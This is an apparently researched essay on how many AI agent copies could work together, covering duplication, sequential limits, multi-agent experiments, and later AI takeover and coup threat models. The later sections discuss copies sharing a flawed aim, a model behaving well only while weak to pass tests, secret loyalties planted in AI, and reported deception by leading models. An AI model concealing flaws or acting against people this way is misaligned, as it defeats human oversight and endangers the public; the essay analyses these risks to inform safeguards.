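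Toby Ord has estimated the exponent λ for groups of AI agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports that Ord compared giving one agent more tokens with dividing the work among several. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent's performance. Each wrote about half as much as the single agent, so by working at the same time they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord found that using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

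If those exponents held for larger groups, the results would be:

| Agents | Speed compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | Total tokens compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | Speed, λ = 0.7 | Total tokens, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 630 times | 16 times |
| 1 million | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 63 times |

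The lower rows extrapolate a long way from four agents, but they show that a company would mainly be buying speed. At λ = 0.5, a million agents could finish in about a day a project that would take one agent three years, but they would use a thousand times as many tokens.

Human researchers duplicate work too, often because they don't know what a rival laboratory is doing. If λ is the same for people and copies, the larger group still makes faster progress, but by a smaller ratio than its advantage in numbers. Even the implausibly low count of 10,000 expert-level copies given earlier would outnumber the world's top AI researchers by more than a hundred to one. At λ = 0.5, those copies would make progress more than ten times as fast as the researchers.

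The margin shrinks further if copies duplicate each other's work more than people do. With invented exponents of λ = 0.4 for 10,000 copies and λ = 0.6 for 100 people, the copies would be only 2.5 times as fast, despite the same hundredfold advantage in numbers.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI increased its token use per researcher 124-fold but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If tokens measured the number of copies and experiments measured progress, λ would be even lower, at about 0.1. But neither is a good measure. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, and agents may have used the tokens to choose better experiments or to do unrelated work.

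### Steps that have to wait

Even copies that never duplicate one another can't do everything at once. Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the largest speedup that N workers can achieve when a share s of the work has to happen in sequence:

**speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

Suppose one instance needs 100 days for a project, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must be done in order. Ten instances finish in 19 days and a hundred in 10.9. A million still need slightly more than 10 days, so no number of copies can make the project more than ten times as fast.

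This formula can be rearranged into the one for the effective number, with s in place of r. A project that is 10 percent sequential therefore has the same ceiling as a panel of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. Duplication imposes no such ceiling. At λ = 0.5, a million copies work a thousand times as fast as one, and a hundred million work ten thousand times as fast.

People face the same limit, though a faster instance can shorten whatever part of the 10 days consists of reasoning.

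AI research has many sequential steps. Trammell notes that a training run contains calculations that depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments side by side but don't necessarily make each one shorter. A company also couldn't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. If each of 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store or test. Researchers have to choose what to try, partly from the results of the last experiment.

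### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, who leads Epoch AI's economics work, thinks standard models of automated research leave out a limit of this kind. The models allow for duplication, but in them enough researchers could still make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

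In his model, the useful amount of research labour is the smaller of two quantities:

- the labour available
- the labour that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine

He calls these methods "parallelization technology". Examples include a simulator that would let engineers test many changes to the factory at once and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If a company has a million AI researchers but methods for using only 10,000 of them on a problem, the other 990,000 contribute nothing to it until the methods improve.

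The limit matters most once AI can do all the work of AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends partly on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast methods for parallel work improve | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research labour | It accelerates as the standard models predict |
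| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research labour | It still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Its growth rate may rise, but doesn't keep rising |

History gives little guidance on which case to expect. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, past growth provides little evidence about the second limit, which could still matter a great deal if the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold.

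He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion in most cases, and objects mainly to forecasts of when it will happen. He also says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. One way to measure it would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model faster to train, for a fixed time and see when additional agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way.

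### The case for a large speed-up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the case that many automated researchers would greatly speed progress. It starts from the number of copies that could run on the chips used for training. If each copy matched a top human researcher, an AI company could have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people work on AI software worldwide, and most are not trying to improve the most capable models.

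Forethought estimates that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months, and guesses that automation could shorten this to a month or two. At λ = 0.5, this three- to sixfold speedup would take 9 to 36 times as much research labour, and Forethought expects labour to increase by several orders of magnitude. So duplication on the scale that Ord measured doesn't undermine this part of the argument. A low ceiling could undermine it, and so could copies that need much more thinking time than experts do. Forethought notes that the first AI systems to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million copies would replace only a few thousand experts.

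The more ambitious claim is that progress might then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the next 3 papers in 1.5 months, and four researchers then write the next 4.5 in about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the calculation reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though physical limits would stop any real process before then. If each doubling instead took three times as many papers, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress would slow down.

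Adding duplication to the first version can reverse its result:

| Value of λ | First three doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Reaches infinity after 8 months |
| 0.7 | 2, 1.8 and 1.7 months | Reaches infinity after 26 months |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.1 and 2.3 months | Slows down |

But this discount doesn't apply to Forethought's estimates from real data, which compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Those researchers were already duplicating one another's work, so copies would do worse than the estimates imply only if they duplicated more than people did.

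Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research done so far doubles. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 doublings, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought guesses 1 to 4 for AI software in general, but lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed, since researchers need chips for experiments. The lower range allows for either acceleration or slowdown. Even at 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year if the first doubling in efficiency took a month.

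Forethought also expects ways around long training runs. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish each run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model. Trammell objects that finding such methods quickly enough is itself research, with its own sequential steps. The two agree that automation would probably bring a large initial speedup, and disagree mainly about what would happen afterwards.

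### Experiments with groups of agents

The experimental results depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which five agents solved 89 percent of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Performance rose steadily with more agents because voting corrected individual mistakes. But on longer tasks, a mistake in one step can spoil the steps that follow. According to the paper, it is an open question when a group does better than one strong model with tools.

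*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four studies in which the gains from more agents levelled off or turned into losses. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. New staff need training, and the number of pairs who might have to talk grows much faster than the number of people. Nine people form 36 pairs, and a thousand form nearly half a million.

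For AI agents, the corresponding burden is reading. If each of 8 agents writes a 500-token message and reads everyone else's, the group reads 28,000 tokens. With 16 times as many agents (128), it reads 290 times as much (8.1 million tokens). *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes the diminishing or negative returns of existing systems to such unlimited reading.

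The paper's own system, ScaleMAS, limits how much each agent reads from a shared pool of messages. Its performance kept rising up to 128 agents, all running on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Nobody assigned the agents separate parts of the task, but as the group grew, more of its correct answers combined evidence that different agents had found. The system also tolerated a failed agent, as seven working agents scored 19.4 percent with or without an eighth that did nothing useful. Those scores are low, and better models might coordinate differently, but the experiment suggests that some of the losses come from poor organisation rather than a fixed limit on copies.

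Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

A team with a clear hierarchy can still fail when no one in it is responsible for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One agent managed the team, dividing a programming job among eight coders who couldn't message one another. The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

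In one job, the agents had 400 artificial patient records from which to build a program that decided whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95 percent target meant treating at least 27. Treating that many at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

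The teams usually missed more cases. In a second job, a news recommender in which popular articles were often misinformation, teams also tended to score lower on safety:

| Model | Change in sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Change in news safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
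| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, 59 points means about 16 more missed cases among the 28 patients with sepsis. Yet the model had the smallest gap on the news job, so a model's results on one team task were a poor predictor of its results on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to an assigned part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Differences in testing the program, finding harmful results and trying to fix them statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. This explanation fit the news recommender less well.

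Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written statement of the safety requirements, together with one coder who was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. This brought the sepsis results back to the single-agent level on every model. On the news job, every model came within a few points of its single-agent result except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

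The experiment shows that eight coders and a manager can make a different choice from the one each would have made alone. Human groups do this too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Darley and Latané's 1968 research on bystanders in emergencies and Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The experiment tested only one company's models, on jobs with a built-in conflict between safety and cost. It doesn't show that teams write worse code in general, since a team that missed more sepsis cases also spent less.

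### Large teams that worked

In September 2026 a few dozen agents completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the largest joint projects by copies of an AI model so far. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, but putting his proof into a form that a computer could check took much more work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

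Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to a platform called Prove2Me solved the problem. The platform kept a map of every statement still to prove and the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could find a piece that was ready to work on. Each piece had its own file, which kept agents from editing the same text.

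Anthropic then tried 1,000 agents without that platform and without a researcher directing them. One agent led and 999 helped. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Anthropic had earlier put about 100 agents on one shared machine, and more than half the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. This time, each agent therefore got its own small virtual machine.

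| | First proof | 1,000-agent proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of code | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Tokens per second, whole team | about 6,300 | about 19,000 |

The second team was about nine times as fast because it wrote a third as much text at three times the rate. Its rate only tripled even though it had at least ten times as many agents. Each of the 1,000 agents averaged only about 19 tokens a second, perhaps because many spent time waiting for a computer to check their work.

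The comparison can't give a value for λ, because the teams differed in much more than size. The second team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the first proof. It also had a list of 60 statements to prove, which already divided up much of the work. But the run shows that 1,000 copies can complete a single connected project in little more than a day. Before the first proof, people had been working on the same formalization since 2024.

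Formal proofs suit large teams unusually well. A computer checks each piece, so an agent can safely build on another's result without reading how it got there. Market research and new drugs have no such checker.

Proving something new is a harder test. Naam argues that adding agents mostly helps solve problems faster and does much less to help solve harder ones. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes a result that would count against the stronger version of that view. According to OpenAI, 10,000 of its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of running time for one agent. Without a comparison with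 smaller teams, it is unclear how many of the 10,000 agents the proof needed. A single success also doesn't show that agents can make repeated breakthroughs, which is what Naam doubts.

### Where copies have an advantage

Some limits on human teams are much weaker for copies. Trammell points out that new instances can start with identical weights and contexts and can share code, experiment logs and other records without years of education or on-the-job training. If an engineer needs a month to learn a large program, 50 new engineers would together spend 50 months learning it. A company could instead have one instance read the program, save its context, and start 50 copies from that point.

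Shared notes can also keep copies from repeating one another's failed experiments. Human laboratories often don't publish their failures, so rivals may repeat them for years. Trammell therefore expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

Unlike human researchers, copies would also presumably not leave to found a competitor. Trammell notes that in some economic models this would greatly speed up technological progress.

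Starting from the same state helps copies divide work but makes pooling their judgements less useful. The 50 copies have the same understanding of the program, including any mistake the first instance made. Trammell compares current models to a hundred Einsteins, who might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain. Until then, a company that wants a second opinion on the program would do better to have a fresh instance, ideally of another developer's model, read the code without the first one's notes.

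## Who directs the AI labour, and what it can do without people

The chips made through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, but these would count against people only if they acted against people. An agent that looks for security holes in a hospital's software adds to human capacity, much as a hired programmer would. Anyone comparing numbers in a conflict therefore has to establish whose side the instances are on.

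### People with AI against AI

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), divide AI systems by the kind of goal they pursue. A short-term system produces work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term system carries out plans that take years and involve many people. Their argument runs:

1. People can use short-term AI for engineering, research and defence against hackers.
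2. A long-term AI that tried to take control would face people equipped with those tools, so being better than unaided people would not be enough.
3. Its special advantage would be long-range planning, where extra intelligence helps least because the distant future is so unpredictable.

The evidence cited for the third step is test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, we would expect company heads to have scored at the very top.

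This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores cover only the human range. A reader commenting on the essay also objects that an AI would need only one long-range plan to work. A large group of instances might not need a brilliant plan, because it could do what a competent company does, but in thousands of places at once.

The division between short-term and long-term AI has held up fairly well. Agents now work on one project for days, but their most impressive results, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are still ones that a computer or an engineer can check.

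The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say chess is an exception because speed matters so much in it.

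The history of chess also shows that people may come to contribute little to a team with AI. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once the programs became so strong that the people were probably superfluous. If other work goes the same way, "people with AI" will mean AI that works on people's behalf. That AI would still count on the human side, but only as long as it did what people wanted.

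Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in particular, because defenders can use it to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. If one in a hundred of 171 million agents acted against people, about 1.7 million would face 169 million that did not. That majority offers less protection than its size suggests, because an attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to find them all. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the number of agents on each side would matter most there.

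*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will arrive over decades, which would give people time to adapt. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

### Copies that share a flaw

The split of 99 to 1 assumes that instances go wrong separately. But if training leaves a flaw in a model's aims, every copy has it. Suppose there are 100 million instances and the chance of a serious flaw is 1 percent (both figures are invented). The result depends on where the flaw arises:

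| Where the flaw arises | Chance that some instances have it | Number affected when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Separately in each instance | almost certain | about 1 million |
| Separately in each of ten equally common models | 10% | usually 10 million |
| In one model that runs every instance | 1% | 100 million |

The average number of flawed instances is 1 million in every row. In the first row, 99 million sound instances are always available to deal with the flawed ones. In the last row, there are usually no flawed instances, but when there are, no sound ones remain to deal with them.

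Copies can fail in the same way without cooperating, as when one instance reviews another's work and misses an error that the other also missed. For instances to act together against people, a shared flaw would have to give them a common aim, and they would have to pursue it despite having different tasks and instructions.

Barak and Edelman think AI systems are unlikely to share an aim. They argue that people would lose control to AI only if every powerful system developed roughly the same long-term goal, and that training on short tasks gives no reason to expect this unless the goal helps with those tasks. This is a good argument about systems that different companies train separately, but it is much weaker for copies of one model, because a single training run could give them all the same goal. People are therefore safer with several independently trained models than with any number of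 copies of one. Even separately trained models make similar errors of fact, though that doesn't show that they would share aims.

One remedy is to have a different system do the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor list simpler and more reliable systems among the possible overseers of more capable ones. In their example of what happens without such variety, one misbehaving agent controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. They see the concentration of power as the main fault in that example, so they recommend decentralisation.

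Identical copies have one safety advantage over people. A developer that finds a flaw in one instance has found it in all of them and can correct them all with one new version, whereas no employer can retrain a million people at once.

Researchers disagree about how likely a flaw is to survive testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. This argument works for flaws that appear early, but a model that behaved well only while it had little power would pass the early tests. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly with AI's help. If that AI is a copy of the suspect model, however, it may have the same flaw.

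### Rulers need people's cooperation

Numbers can protect people regardless of how well they work or think, because a ruler needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence does much to keep states roughly in line with what their citizens want, perhaps more than elections do. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

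Kulveit and colleagues offer "rentier states" as a partial precedent for a government that needs its people less. These states live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to have less say. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect if most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits. AI could also reduce a government's need for its people more than oil does, because oil can't replace the police or the civil service.

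Norway is one exception to the precedent. It discovered large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a great deal. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its government and army.

People's power to stop a ruler by refusing to take part weakens well before the ruler can do without them entirely. Suppose a security force has 100,000 members and an illegal seizure of power needs 10,000 of them. The seizure fails unless at least one member in ten is willing to take part. If AI did most of the work and the seizure needed only 100 people, one willing member in a thousand would be enough.

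In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in this way, including in an established democracy. They give three reasons. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI systems could put secret loyalties into them. And a few insiders could have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at developing weapons or planning. Their proposed safeguards include independent checks for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical government systems from several suppliers.

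Such a coup might not leave its human leader in charge. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that anyone attempting one would probably make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power. The danger from people who control AI therefore overlaps with the danger from AI that nobody controls.

Exclusive use of the best AI may not last long. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that rivals and eventually open models will catch up. That would make it harder for one group to stay far ahead, but would also let more small groups cause serious disruption.

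Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He argues that they describe how each loss of human influence leads to the next but say little about the resistance those losses would provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for instance, has stronger protections for workers than the United States.

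These points make a smooth, worldwide loss of influence less likely. But a strike works by stopping something others need, so it loses its force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. People who want to set limits on AI would have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still depended on them.

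AI systems could preserve the check by refusing unlawful orders. When 100,000 soldiers receive such an order, each decides separately, and a minority who refuse can be enough to stop it. But with 100,000 copies of one model, a single developer's training largely determines how all of them respond. They could refuse more reliably than soldiers would, or they could all comply.

### Work that needs hands

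AI instances also depend on people for physical work. In 2024 Meta reported that, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most of the faults were in hardware. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but people still had to replace broken parts.

If a tenth of a company's chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. A failure of the cooling or the electricity supply would stop them all much sooner. Making new chips takes far more labour than replacing old ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees, and it relies on other companies for its machines, chemicals and power.

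For now, an AI that got rid of people would soon stop running. That is a strong reason to doubt any scenario in which today's AI systems do without humanity, but it gives less protection against an AI that keeps people working. Firms depend on their employees, who mostly do what they are paid to do, and an AI with money could hire staff too. The workers it needed would be a small part of humanity. If a few million people kept the power stations, chip factories and data centres running, the other eight billion could not stop the AI by refusing to work.

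Robots could eventually remove this dependence, but there are far fewer robots than instances. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate there would be about 5.5 million by the end of 2026. Most are built to repeat a limited set of movements in a factory, and they can't walk over to a broken machine and repair it.

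Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, and its competitor IDC put them at about 18,000. Even by the higher figure, the chips made through 2027 could run between 1,800 and 9,500 frontier agents for every humanoid shipped in 2025.

A robot can't be copied the way a model can. If annual robot shipments doubled every year from 18,000, they would reach 10 million in about nine years, or in about four if they grew fivefold every year.

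### How well language models drive robots

The software is improving much faster than the number of machines. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already produce the movements. Anthropic concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without such a controller.

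In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was unusually good at 3D modelling. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five attempts it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) is a more systematic test. It uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice rounds and may keep only the notes and code it writes from them. It then tries the task ten times, each in a new room with different details.

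| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score, with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra always managed to fit a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Repairing equipment in a data centre may involve loose cables and tight spaces, which could make it more like loading the dishwasher than fitting the part.

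Real robots do worse than the simulated one, though the two tests use different tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model in these tests to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others.

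Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same acceleration across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Two language models now rank above every system designed specifically for robots. Playground calculates that, if the recent pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark that uses real robots within a year, though three months is a short period from which to project a year.

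An 80 percent success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. A ten-step repair with an 80 percent chance of success at each step would succeed only 11 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent per step, about one repair in ten would fail. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, says that language models also leave long gaps between commands because they take time to think and the internet connection adds delay. According to the essay, these problems should be solvable, and agents may soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet.

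If a model learns to repair data centres, every suitable robot could use the skill as soon as its owner installed the software. The number of robots would then limit how much physical work AI could do, and running more instances would make little difference.

### Who decides what the instances do

AI labour is spread out in some ways and concentrated in others, because different parties control different things:

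| Party | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Customer | the task, the data and the tools each instance gets |
| Developer | the weights, and with them the habits and flaws of every copy |
| Owner of the chips | whether the machines run, and for whom |

Millions of people and companies set the tasks, so these may be as varied as human work done at a computer.

Very few developers train the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, but they direct a far larger share of the most capable instances, because much of the remaining capacity runs weaker models or isn't used for language models at all. A company with a tenth of the chips made through 2027 could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents, while Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees. A developer can also change how its agents behave with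 a software update, whereas Walmart can tell its employees what to do but can't replace their habits and beliefs that way.

A cloud company could in principle cut off a developer's AI instances against the developer's wishes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google.

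Some cloud companies also sell access to the models. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to other work, but it trained the models, so any flaw in the models' aims would also be present on Microsoft's machines.

Open models spread control more widely. Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. But those copies also began with the same weights, and a correction takes effect only where the operator installs it.

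The machines are also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths of Anthropic's computing power. Cutting the electricity to that one site could have stopped a large part of the company's AI labour, whereas human labour can't be stopped this way. This concentration makes it easier for a government to inspect or shut down AI labour, and easier for a small group to take control of it.

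So people have an advantage in being spread out, but a smaller one than comparing billions of people with a few models suggests. Human effort is partly concentrated too, because governments and large employers direct much of it, though each of their subordinates can still object. People's advantage would grow if the leading developers kept growing faster than the rest of the industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic reached the 80 percent share of computing power in Epoch AI's illustration, split it equally and each relied on one main model, a flaw in either model could affect two fifths of the world's AI labour.
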